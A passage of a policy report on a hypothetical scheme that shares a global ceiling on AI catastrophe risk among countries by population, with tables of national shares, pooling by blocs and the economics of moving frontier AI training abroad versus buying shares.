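# Moving frontier AI development to populous countries under equal per-capita risk shares

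## Limits on AI risk, equal national shares, and where frontier AI is built today

Equal per-capita risk shares are a hypothetical way to limit the risk from artificial intelligence (AI). States would agree on the highest yearly probability of an AI-caused catastrophe they would accept, and divide it among countries in proportion to population. AI development could continue in each country until it had used up that country's share. All numbers below for the scheme itself are assumptions.

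The scheme would leave some developers without enough of their country's risk share for the work they want to do. Suppose an American company wants to train a new model in a year when the United States has used up its share. India has more than four times as many people, so its share is more than four times as large, and it has used almost none of it. The company could make its programme safer, wait, buy part of another country's share if the rules allow it, or move the work to India. A move would matter to people outside both countries, because a catastrophe might spread beyond the country hosting the computers, and Indian regulators might be less able than American ones to inspect and stop the work.

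Frontier AI development means training and testing the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and using them inside the company that builds them. The definition includes internal use because developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). One developer's whole frontier programme counts here as one project, the unit that uses up a share.

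Catastrophic risk has no single definition. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote numerical thresholds from two companies. The developer xAI sets its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A yearly limit of 1% would mean something very different under each definition. States would have to pick one, but the choice would have little effect on where developers go, as long as every project faces the same definition.

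### From a developer's tolerance to a ceiling for the world

Risk managers start from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that an activity must not exceed. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer to state it as probability times severity per unit of time. A one-in-ten yearly chance of $1 billion in damage and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of $100 billion then count the same, at $100 million a year. Where nobody can price the harm, they would describe a harmful scenario in words and cap its probability, such as a 10% yearly cap on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A ceiling on catastrophic risk works the same way, because the definition of catastrophe fixes the severity and the agreement would fix only the yearly probability.

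Older industries have such numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These rates apply to a single aircraft or plant and do not limit how many operate, so the expected number of accidents rises as more are added.

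A tolerance for one AI developer has the same gap in it. Assume that every developer keeps its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe to 0.1%. With ten developers, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is just under 1% a year. With twenty it is just under 2%, and nobody has broken a rule. In general, if project k carries a yearly risk r_k and the risks are independent, the total risk R is

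R = 1 − (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_n)

which for small risks comes close to the plain sum r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n. A global ceiling B requires that R stay at or below B. Once development has reached the ceiling, a new project can start only if the risk of some other project falls. Independence is a convenient assumption and probably a false one. Developers copy one another's methods, so a single flaw could sit in several projects at once, and the sum would then overstate the total. A race between developers could also make each project riskier than it would be alone.

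Campos and colleagues do not fully separate the two ideas. They define a tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems but, in the absence of a regulator, ask each developer to set and document its own. They hold that regulators should, in principle, set the level through a democratically legitimate process.

Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the difference in risk compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. Each new model can then seem to add little risk while the absolute risk across the industry rises unnoticed. A global ceiling would count the risk from all models toward a single limit.

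### Equal shares per person

Dividing the ceiling by population gives country i the national share

s_i = B × (population of i / world population)

and the shares of all countries add up to B. If B were 1% a year (an assumption), a country with a tenth of the world's people would hold a share of 0.1%. Its unused share is what remains after subtracting the risks of the projects that count against it.

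An attribution rule decides which state a project counts against. This could be the home state, where the developer has its headquarters, or the host state, where the development takes place. If projects count against the home state, moving the computers abroad frees no room in that state's share unless the headquarters moves too. Moving only the work helps a developer if at least part of the risk counts against the host state.

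Nobody knows B, but the formula requires only the ratio r/B to determine whether a country is large enough for a project. A project with risk r fits within a country's share, if no other project is using it, when r/B is no larger than the country's fraction of world population. A project that uses a twentieth of the ceiling therefore needs a country with at least a twentieth of the world's people, whether the ceiling is 1% or 0.01%.

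The argument for equal per-capita shares is that everyone alive bears the risk of a global catastrophe and nobody has a better claim than anyone else to impose it on others, so permission to create that risk should belong to people equally and to states only on their behalf. The idea comes from climate policy. In 1991, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi argued that all people have an equal claim on the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, and that national emission rights should be proportional to population.

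### Why nobody could run the scheme today

An emissions budget is measured in tonnes, which inspectors can estimate from the fuel a country burns. The AI scheme has no such budget or unit.

No agreement sets B. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early proposal for a worldwide limit, would instead ban any AI system that takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to develop, and regulate systems above 10^21. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and the calculations they carry out, serves as a proxy for what a model can do, and yearly reviews would revise the thresholds as algorithms improve. The limit applies to each system separately and is identical in every member state, so a developer would gain nothing by moving between members. National shares give developers a reason to move, because the same project can be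 lawful in a country with room left in its share and unlawful in a country without it.

Developers' own rules do not contain the missing numbers. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risk, against 65 criteria. No company stated its tolerance as a product of probability and severity. OpenAI gives no probability of severe harm that it would accept. xAI has a figure for misuse but none for loss of control, the case in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Google DeepMind declines to set explicit acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Meta scored highest for setting a tolerance, with only 22%. The study comes from SaferAI, which also led the work on Campos and colleagues' framework. It scores companies against that framework, so the scores partly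 measure distance from one group's idea of good practice. Whether a company gives a probability depends less on judgment, and any reader can check it in the frameworks.

Even if states agreed on B, a regulator would need a yearly probability for each project to debit a share, and Ziosi and colleagues explain why such figures are hard to obtain. Companies mostly work with capability thresholds, levels of performance at which they apply stronger safeguards. A threshold describes what a model can do, while the chance of a catastrophe also depends on who wants to misuse the model and what other resources they have. For loss of control, there is no relevant accident record from which to estimate a rate. Regulators could ask experts for estimates, but the proper use and limits of that method for frontier AI remain underexplored. Researchers have, however, applied a quantitative method to nine cybersecurity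 risks, breaking each attack into steps and estimating each step.

The regulator would then have to add up the risks. A single project may raise the chance of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for combining such different dangers into one total as underdeveloped. A single figure can also hide the uncertainty behind it. If experts put a project's risk anywhere between 0.01% and 1% a year (assumed figures), the project might use up a hundredth of a 1% ceiling or all of it. Whoever chose the estimate would in effect decide whether the developer had to leave.

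A regulator might instead measure risk by something countable, such as compute or the number of projects, but this would be a poor proxy. Two projects with equal compute and very different safeguards would count equally against a national share, so a developer could not free up any of the share by being careful.

Too much is missing to forecast what equal shares would do in a particular year. The question is still worth studying because location matters under any global limit that gives countries separate portions, whether of risk, compute or licences. Negotiators who favour equal portions as fair would want to know where the work might go before they signed. Part of the answer doesn't depend on risk estimates. Population figures show which countries would have more room than others, and governments have imposed uneven limits on other industries for decades, and researchers have studied the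 results.

### Where frontier AI is built today

Equal shares would conflict with how AI compute is distributed today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined. The estimate, from October 2026, is based on customs records, which can be used this way because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging.

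The American share appears to be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate, puts the US share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number. Many of those chips are weaker models, so China's share of computing power is much lower. The article wrongly places Epoch AI within the University of Washington, which is a reason for some care with its figures.

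Figures from the year before are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75% of the total performance in its dataset and China at 15%. China's share may not have fallen from 15% to 10%, since the first figure comes from a dataset of supercomputers and the second from a tally of chip shipments. Smuggling also makes China's share more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a median of 660,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. The smuggled chips would then make up about 4% of the world total at the median, with a range of 2% to 9%.

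The gap is wider at the largest sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China by AI computing capacity. The campus has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

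Developers from outside the United States and China do very little frontier training. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, with data to August 2026, and found that the two countries account for nearly all of it. Stanford HAI instead counted the notable models each country produced in 2025, and found 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. India, Indonesia and Nigeria are not on that list, but it covers only selected places. A notable model may also fall well short of the frontier, so the count overstates the smaller producers' role in frontier development.

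Both tallies go by the home country of the developer or of the model's authors, so an American company that trained a model in a foreign data centre would still count as American. Several leading companies have also stopped disclosing details of their training, so analysts have to estimate them.

Nearly all of these numbers are based on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and roughly 70% of its AI compute, so an error of several percentage points would not remove the mismatch.

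## Unused shares: which countries would have room, and for how many projects

A country's share of the ceiling depends only on its population, so it is easy to calculate in advance. The standard population figures are the UN Population Division's, last updated in 2024. Worldometer lists the UN's 2026 projections by country, and *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, gives the matching world total of 8.30 billion.

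The last three columns below show how many projects would fit into each share if every project used 5%, 2% or 1% of the global ceiling. These project sizes are assumptions. The counts also assume that each project counts against its host state's share, that nothing else uses that share, and that countries don't trade shares.

| | Population, 2026 (millions) | Share of the ceiling | Projects at 5% | Projects at 2% | Projects at 1% |
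|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,476.6 | 17.8% | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| China | 1,412.9 | 17.0% | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| United States | 349.0 | 4.2% | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Indonesia | 287.9 | 3.5% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Nigeria | 242.4 | 2.9% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 11.6 | 0.14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | 5.9 | 0.07% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All countries, separately | 8,300.7 | 100% | 6 | 23 | 61 |
| The ceiling, undivided | 8,300.7 | 100% | 20 | 50 | 100 |

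### The smallest country that can host a project

Projects come in large units. A developer that cuts its programme into ten small ones, each with a tenth of the compute, ends up with ten weaker models and no frontier model. A country with room for half a project therefore has room for none. With r for a project's risk and B for the ceiling, as before, the smallest population that can host one is

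minimum population = (r/B) × world population

and a larger country can host as many projects as fit whole into its share.

If a project uses 5% of the ceiling, a country needs about 415 million people to host one. Only India and China are that large. Each could host three projects, with 2% to 3% of the ceiling left over. The United States, the third most populous country, is 66 million people short.

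At 2%, the minimum population drops to 166 million, and eight countries qualify. India and China could host eight projects each, the United States two, and Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh one each.

At 1% the minimum is 83 million and 19 countries qualify, among them Japan, Mexico, Ethiopia, Egypt and Vietnam. Germany is the smallest and exceeds the minimum by only about 640,000 people. World population is growing by 0.83% a year, which raises the minimum by about 700,000 a year, while Germany's population is shrinking by about 430,000 a year. On those trends, Germany would lose its only project and China its seventeenth in 2027. An agreement would need to fix the shares for several years at a time so that a change in birth rates could not make a lawful project unlawful during that period.

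The UAE could host a project only if the project used no more than 0.14% of the ceiling, about a seventh of the smallest size in the table. Singapore's limit is half that.

### Stranded shares and regional pools

At 5%, the world has room for 20 projects, but the national shares have room for only six. The other 14 places cannot be used because the remaining risk allowed under the ceiling is split among countries that each have too little for another project. At 2%, 27 of 50 places cannot be used, and at 1%, 39 of 100.

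The same problem arises inside a single AI system. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk continuously, divides a system's risk budget among its datasets, hardware and models. One component can exceed its part while the total stays within budget, if another uses less than its part. National shares require every country to stay within its own share, which is stricter than keeping the world total under the ceiling.

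Stranded shares keep the total risk below the agreement's ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1% a year and each project carries a risk of 0.05% (both assumed). Six projects fit, with a total risk of 0.3%. If developers make every project five times safer, at 0.01%, each uses 1% of the ceiling and 61 fit. Filling all 61 places would raise the total risk to 0.61%, about double, even though each project is safer. The total would still be below the ceiling, but a government used to 0.3% might object.

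Countries could recover some stranded places by pooling their shares. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related principle that risk managers already accept within a single organisation, under which a risk is acceptable if equal or greater reductions have been made elsewhere. A pool would apply this principle across borders, so one member could exceed its share if the others left enough of theirs unused.

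Pooling shares can have a large effect. The 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have about 705 million people, or 8.5% of the world total. The next table compares how many projects the members of three blocs could host separately and together.

| Bloc | Share of the ceiling | At 5%: separate / pooled | At 2%: separate / pooled | At 1%: separate / pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
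| ASEAN | 8.5% | 0 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 5 / 8 |
| European Union | 5.4% | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 5 |
| Africa | 19.1% | 0 / 3 | 1 / 9 | 5 / 19 |

If all three blocs pooled their shares, the world would have room for 11 projects at 5% each, up from six. The remaining nine places still could not be used, partly because pools have leftovers too. ASEAN, for example, would use 5% of the ceiling and leave 3.5% unused.

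Pooling would help a small hub most. Singapore has less than 1% of ASEAN's people and could never host a project on its own share, but it could host one on the bloc's. The other members would have to agree, and Indonesia, with 41% of the bloc's population, might reasonably want the project for itself. The UAE could not host a project by pooling with its closest partners. The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council have 62 million people, about 0.75% of the world total, which is too few even for a 1% project.

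The arithmetic works for any pool of countries, not only neighbours or poorer ones. The United States and the United Kingdom together have 419 million people, just enough for one project at 5%. If the agreement allowed any two states to pool, American developers might look for a partner country with an unused share before looking for a new site. Buying another country's share would have a similar effect, and the next section compares the cost of buying with the cost of moving.

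### When small risks add up

All these counts simply add the projects' risks together, which is accurate enough when the risks are small and independent. Even if we assume a ceiling of 10% and a risk of 0.5% per project, the exact formula would allow 21 projects instead of 20.

Simple addition does not work for large risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes from 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, they put five of the risks above 10% over five years and the rest above 5%. Those minimum values add up to 145%, which is impossible for a probability. If the risks are treated as independent, the same values give a 78% chance of at least one catastrophic outcome over the five years. The experts were judging worldwide risks rather than single projects,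 and according to the paper, biases may have inflated their answers. But if the true figures are close to these, a regulator could not use simple addition, and states would have to greatly reduce the risks before a ceiling of 1% a year meant anything.

Dependence does more damage to the scheme than large numbers do, and it can do so inside a single project. Suppose a developer relies on two safeguards, and a catastrophe needs both to fail. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, explains why the chance of that may be much higher than it looks. If q₁ and q₂ are the safeguards' separate chances of failure, and q_cc is the chance that a common cause defeats both at once, then the chance that both fail is

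q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

In an example with assumed figures, two safeguards each fail one time in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. A common cause that disables both one time in ten thousand would make a double failure about a hundred times more likely. A regulator who overlooked the common cause might estimate a project's risk at 0.05% of the ceiling and approve it for Singapore, when the actual risk was 5% of the ceiling, which only India or China would have room for.

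Projects can also affect one another. *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) lists four kinds of dependence between reactors at the same nuclear plant: an event in one reactor can cause an event in another, reactors can share equipment, similar parts can fail for the same reason, and an outside event such as a flood can hit several reactors at once. AI projects could plausibly depend on one another in similar ways. For example, thieves could steal one developer's model and use it to attack another developer, or several projects could rent the same data centres.

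Such links can make the total risk lower than the sum of the projects' individual risks, when a shared flaw makes catastrophes coincide, or higher, when each new project makes the others more dangerous. *CENTRY* requires any excess over the sum to fit within the budget as well. States could do the same by holding part of the ceiling in reserve. A reserve of one-fifth (again an assumption) would cut India's share to 14.2% of the ceiling and China's to 13.6%. Each could then host two projects at 5% instead of three, and the world total would fall from six to four.

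### The United States loses most, and China has room

If risk is proportional to compute and the world is exactly at its risk ceiling, the United States would account for 72% of the risk on Epoch AI's figures but hold a share of only 4.2%. It would have to cut 94% of its frontier development. Neither assumption is likely to be true, but they give a sense of scale. A small hub might have to cut a larger fraction, but no other country would have to cut nearly as much in total.

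China, by contrast, has about 10% of the compute and would hold 17% of the ceiling, so its unused share would be about 7% of the ceiling. That is more than the shares of Indonesia and Nigeria combined. China is both the second-largest AI power and the second most populous country, which is easy to overlook because discussions of equal shares tend to picture a transfer from rich countries to poor ones.

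How much room China has depends on the size of each project. Epoch AI counts six leading Chinese AI firms. If each ran a project using 5% of the ceiling, China could host only three of them and would have no room for foreign projects. At 2% per project, all six would fit, with room for two more, and at 1% there would be room for 11 more. China's room may also shrink. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI and Europe, assumes that China's share of world AI compute, measured by electrical power, will reach about 15% by 2031. On the same crude assumptions as before, that would leave China 2% of the ceiling.

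Even so, American negotiators would find the comparison with China hard to accept. At 5%, the United States could keep no projects at home, while China could keep three. At 2%, the United States could keep two and China all six of its own. India has more room than China because it has a larger share and almost no frontier development, but American officials regard China as their main rival.

### The complaint of the small hubs

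The UAE and Singapore would have a different complaint. Their shares are too small for any project of the sizes considered here, however good their data centres or regulators are.

Europe 2031 lists announced AI data centres with a total capacity of 5 gigawatts in the UAE, and three large projects in India with the same total. It puts world capacity at about 373 gigawatts by 2031, so each country's sites would make up about 1.3% of the total. That is a small fraction of India's share of the world population, but almost ten times the UAE's.

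Much of this investment has not yet been made, however. The 5 gigawatts have only been announced, and Europe 2031 warns that projects of this size may not be completed. Investors who saw an agreement coming could change their plans. Existing data centres would also keep some of their value, because they could still serve finished models to customers, which this report does not count as frontier development. The complaint is strongest for sites that companies have already built for training. An agreement could address it with a transition period, in which shares start close to current activity and move toward equality by a fixed date. Climate negotiators have discussed that approach for emissions.

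A second complaint is that letting India host 17 projects and Singapore none seems to ignore sovereign equality, the principle that states have equal legal standing whatever their size. But equal shares per state would be worse for almost everyone. Divided among 195 states, the ceiling would give each about 0.5%, so no state could host even a 1% project without pooling shares. Each Singaporean would also hold 250 times as much of the ceiling as each Indian. On the egalitarian view they should have equal claims, as they do under per-capita shares, and Singapore's share is small only because few people live there.

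Guaranteeing small states a minimum share can also push the total over the ceiling. If every state received at least 1% of the ceiling, the shares would add up to at least 195% of it.

The most serious complaint is that a rule based on population could move a project from a state that supervises it well to one that does not, because population does not determine how well a government supervises AI. Egalitarians can reply that a share only entitles a country to a certain amount of risk, and that a country with poor supervision uses up its share faster. If poor supervision doubles the risk of each project, a country whose share would otherwise cover two projects can host only one.

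That reply works only if the regulator measures the difference. If it counts compute instead, or assigns every project a standard risk, the true total risk can exceed the ceiling while the accounts show full compliance. The small hubs are right about this, but it is a reason to improve measurement, and perhaps to set a minimum standard for hosts, not to give the UAE or Singapore a larger share. A later section covers how much supervision differs between the likely hosts.

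### Residents or citizens

Shares "in proportion to population" depend on who is counted. UN figures, including those in the tables above, use what *Most Populated Countries in the World 2026* calls the de facto definition, which counts people where they live, whatever their nationality. Counting only nationals would make little difference for most countries, but it would change the UAE's result almost ninefold.

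The UAE does not publish its population by nationality. GLMM, a research programme on migration in the Gulf, estimates it in *UAE- A methodology for estimating the Emirati and non-Emirati populations (2010-2022)* by taking the last official figure for citizens, from 2010, and adding births and subtracting deaths for each later year. It arrives at 1.33 million Emiratis among 10.29 million residents in mid-2022, or 13%, which makes 87% of residents foreign. The method assumes that few Emiratis emigrate and few foreigners gain citizenship. GLMM says that nobody can check the estimate's accuracy because the 2010 figure is itself a projection from a 2005 census. Migration Policy Institute's *United Arab Emirates*, using UN data, puts the foreign share at 74% in 2024, which is lower but still a large majority.

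The UAE's share of the ceiling is 0.14% if all residents count and 0.016% if only its 1.33 million citizens do. It could not host a project in any of the three cases with either share, so the choice between counting residents and counting citizens is mainly a matter of principle.

The case for counting citizens is that a state is supposed to hold its share on behalf of its people. Foreign workers in the UAE have no vote, and most will eventually leave. If residents were counted, the Emirati government would control nearly nine people's worth of risk for each citizen. It could also enlarge its share by admitting more workers. Foreigners accounted for 89% of the country's population growth between 2010 and 2022, as calculated from GLMM's figures.

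These objections are weaker than they look. If a state could hold a share only for people who have a say in its government, many citizens of authoritarian states would also be excluded. That would put China's share in doubt, which would matter more than the UAE's because it is much larger. The incentive to admit workers is slight, since the UAE could double its population and still hold less than 0.3% of the ceiling.

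The egalitarian argument requires that everyone count once, and counting residents comes closer to this than counting citizens. A count of citizens includes dual citizens twice, leaves out stateless people, and relies on numbers that some governments don't publish. But states disagree about who is a resident, so an agreement would need one definition for all its members. The UAE's 2005 census, for example, included foreigners only if they held a valid residence permit or came from another Gulf state, according to GLMM, so migrants without papers would not have counted toward any country's share.

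The choice between counting residents and counting citizens matters more to countries near a threshold. The Navhind Times' *India-UAE, India-US among top 10 migration corridors in 2024*, a newspaper report on the International Organization for Migration's latest survey, puts the number of people living outside their country of birth at 304 million, or 3.7% of humanity. The route from India to the UAE is the fifth-largest in the world, but crediting those migrants to India would add well under 1% to its share. The United States qualifies for its second project at 2% by only 17 million people, and about 11 million people born in Mexico alone live there. Counting citizens could therefore leave the United States with one project instead of two, but this is uncertain because many of those migrants have become citizens and Americans abroad would be added to its total.

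## Relocation: what would have to move, and when moving beats buying

A developer whose home country has used up its risk share would have to move only part of its frontier project, not the whole company. The parts of a project can be in different countries, and which ones have to move depends on the attribution rule.

The chips sit in data centres, which need a great deal of power and cooling. A developer would rarely ship them abroad, because it can rent or build capacity there instead, though the choice of countries is limited. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing) in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered graphics processing units, the usual chips for AI. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52.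 Many of these regions are probably far too small for frontier training.

Staff can control the chips from another continent. The model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are only a large file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line could transfer in under half an hour. The corporate seat is the country where the company is headquartered and legally registered. Users all over the world reach the model online.

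### Whose share the project uses

Suppose an American developer keeps its headquarters and staff in California but trains its models in a rented data centre in India. Its project uses 2% of the global ceiling. Two other American projects of the same size already count against the US share of 4.2%, leaving 0.2% free. The project sizes and all prices and costs below are assumptions.

| Attribution rule | Whose share the project uses | What the developer must move to change this |
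|---|---|---|
| Place of training | India: 2% | The computing |
| Developer's nationality | United States: 2% | The corporate seat |
| Place of use | Each country with users, in proportion to use | The users, by leaving a market |
| Half place of training, half nationality | India: 1%, United States: 1% | The computing for one half, the seat for the other |

If risk counts against the country where a model is trained, the developer can shift it to India by leasing computing capacity there, without moving any staff from California. Such a territorial rule encourages moves because computing is one of the easier parts of a project to place abroad. The rule would also have to cover testing and internal use, which are part of frontier development. If the developer copied the finished weights to California and ran the model there, some of the risk would count against the United States again. To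 avoid that, it would have to keep the model running in India and have its staff connect remotely. India would then be responsible for a project whose managers all live elsewhere. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that a government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without gaining control of it.

If nationality decides, the lease in India achieves nothing. The developer could instead leave its chips in California and re-register in India. But its original country may still assert control, as China did with Manus, a company that makes an AI agent. Manus announced in July 2025 that it had moved from Beijing to Singapore. It also reincorporated there, moved its core team and left little of its operations in China (Zhang, 2026). The American company Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. In April 2026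 China ordered the two companies to undo the deal (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). Chinese officials had pointed out that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Gordon, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). According to DIGITIMES, the investigation centred on the transfer of Manus's engineers. China also requires a licence to take advanced AI algorithms out of the country.

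Manus had moved more than its address, and its home state still asserted control over it. Gordon doubts that Manus was particularly strategic, so a government would probably try harder to keep a frontier developer. Under a nationality rule, however, the home state would also have a reason to cooperate, because each developer that re-registers abroad frees part of that state's risk share. The United States might welcome a change of registration that left the laboratories in California. An agreement would therefore need a test to detect moves made only on paper, such as the "real economic link" test that a later section covers.

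A place-of-use rule is harder to escape, since a developer cannot relocate its customers. If people everywhere used AI equally, each country's part of the risk would match its share, and no country would use up its share before the others. But use is unequal, and a developer might withdraw from countries whose shares were full. The rule also works badly before release, when a catastrophe could already occur but the only users are the developer's staff, so all of the risk would count against the United States unless the staff moved.

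A split limits what a developer can gain from moving either part. In the example, training in India would still leave 1% counting against the US share, which has only 0.2% free. But if all American developers trained in India, the US share could cover four projects of this size instead of two. If each project carried a 5% risk, the US share would be too small for even one trained at home, but it could cover one trained in India, since only 2.5% would count against each country.

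### Ships, aircraft and traded goods

Climate accounting uses similar rules. Countries report their emissions and set targets by territory, but statisticians also calculate consumption-based totals, which add the emissions from making a country's imports and subtract those from making its exports. Our World in Data's *How do CO2 emissions compare when we adjust for trade?* finds that imports carry more emissions than exports in most of the Americas and Western Europe and in many African countries, while the reverse is usually true in Eastern Europe and Asia. When a country's territorial emissions fall and its consumption-based emissions rise, it has probably shifted some of them abroad. Counting AI risk by both place of training and place of use would allow the same check. If American developers moved their training to India, the United States' measured risk would fall in the first count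 but not in the second.

Ships are a closer match for AI projects because a ship's owner, registration, manager and crew may each come from a different country. The secretariat of the UN climate convention gave negotiators eight options for dealing with emissions from international transport (UNFCCC, 1996). One would assign the emissions to the country that sells the fuel, but ships and aircraft could refuel elsewhere. Another would assign them by the company's nationality, though airlines could move their base to another country.

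Assigning shipping emissions by ownership rather than registration would have made a large difference. Panama and Liberia registered 28.5% of the world's cargo tonnage in 1995, although neither was among the 19 main countries of ownership in 1992. Greek and Japanese owners held 28.1% of the tonnage, but Greece and Japan registered only 11.1%. The UNFCCC notes that countries of registration often have little direct responsibility for how the ships operate. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* lists eight criteria, the first of which is whether a country can control the emissions that count against it. That would be a sensible first criterion for AI as well.

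Climate negotiators have never agreed on a rule for assigning emissions from international aviation and shipping to countries. According to UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA*, they discussed the matter again in November 2025 and carried it over to June 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of global CO₂ consumption-based emissions*, updated in November 2026, still includes these emissions only in the global total. National targets could work without them because international transport accounted for only about 4% of global emissions in the 1990s. An AI agreement with the same gap would not cover the very projects that had moved.

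### Waiting, reducing risk, buying or moving

If the developer in the example is still in California and its risk counts against the country where it trains, it has four options. It could wait, but the American share would have more room only if one of the other two American projects closed or became safer. It could cut its own risk from 2% of the ceiling to the 0.2% still unused. It could buy share from another country, if the agreement allows this, or move its computing. It could also combine the first three, for example by halving its risk and buying most of the share it still lacked.

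Moving is the cheapest option when

M + F < W, M + F < S and M + F < p × r

Here M is the extra yearly cost of working abroad, including one-off costs spread over several years, and F is what the host state charges for the use of its share. W is the profit lost by waiting, and S is the cost of making the project safe enough to fit at home. The yearly price of one percentage point of the ceiling is p, and r is the number of points the project uses. For simplicity, this ignores the 0.2 points still free in the United States. The project must also be worth more than M + F, or the developer would give it up.

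The last inequality puts a limit on the price of share. A developer that can move will not pay more than

p = (M + F) / r

per point. Suppose that moving to India costs $4 billion a year and India charges nothing. A developer with a 2% project would then pay at most $2 billion per point. If moving cost only $1 billion, it would pay at most $500 million. The developers that find it hardest to move would set the upper limit on the market price, and even they would refuse to pay more if waiting or reducing risk were cheaper. A later section looks at what moving would actually cost.

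Riskier projects have more to gain from moving. At a price of $1 billion per percentage point of risk, a 2% project would pay $2 billion to stay at home, which is less than the $4 billion cost of moving. A 5% project would pay $5 billion to stay, so it would move if moving also cost $4 billion. Only India and China have enough room in their risk shares for it. Once there, it would also have less reason to become safer. Removing a point of risk saves $1 billion for a developer that buys share, but nothing for one that uses free room in India, at least until India's share fills up.

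India might not give its room away, though. If it can sell two points for $2 billion, hosting the project for free costs it $2 billion in lost sales. It would accept a lower fee only if it valued the jobs, taxes or influence that came with the project. If those benefits are worth H to India, the lowest fee it would accept is p × r − H, and moving beats buying only if M, what the developer loses by moving, is less than H.

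Trade in shares should therefore reduce relocation. Sellers will compete and shares will be cheap unless developers together need the whole ceiling, in which case countries with unused share can charge more for it. A buyer can also combine small amounts from several countries, while a developer that moves needs one country with enough unused share for the whole project. Without trade, India's unused share could be used only for projects in India, and moving looks much better. The main obstacle to a working market is that India and China together hold 35% of the ceiling and could refuse to sell, either to raise the price or to attract developers.

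Plan A, a proposal by Larsen and colleagues, includes a market for a related kind of permit. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries would cap their production of computing hardware and robots, sell permits to the highest bidders and let companies trade them. They would also confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, so companies could buy permits for more capacity but would have little freedom over where to put it. The permits cover hardware, which is a poor proxy for risk.

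### When trade in AI replaces trade in shares

Production can also shift between countries without any company moving. Copeland and Taylor (2005) made this argument about national limits on greenhouse gases in *Free trade and global warming*. Their model has a dirty good, a clean good and many countries, each with a fixed supply of skilled labour. Every government auctions its emission quota to local firms as permits. If firms cannot sell permits abroad and a treaty moves part of one country's quota to another, the first country makes less of the dirty good and more of the clean one, and the second does the opposite. The two changes cancel out, so world output and prices stay the same, and each country imports what it no longer makes.

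The surprising part is that permits end up costing the same in both countries. Competition removes profits in both industries, so each good's price equals its unit cost:

c_dirty(w, τ) = p_dirty and c_clean(w, τ) = 1

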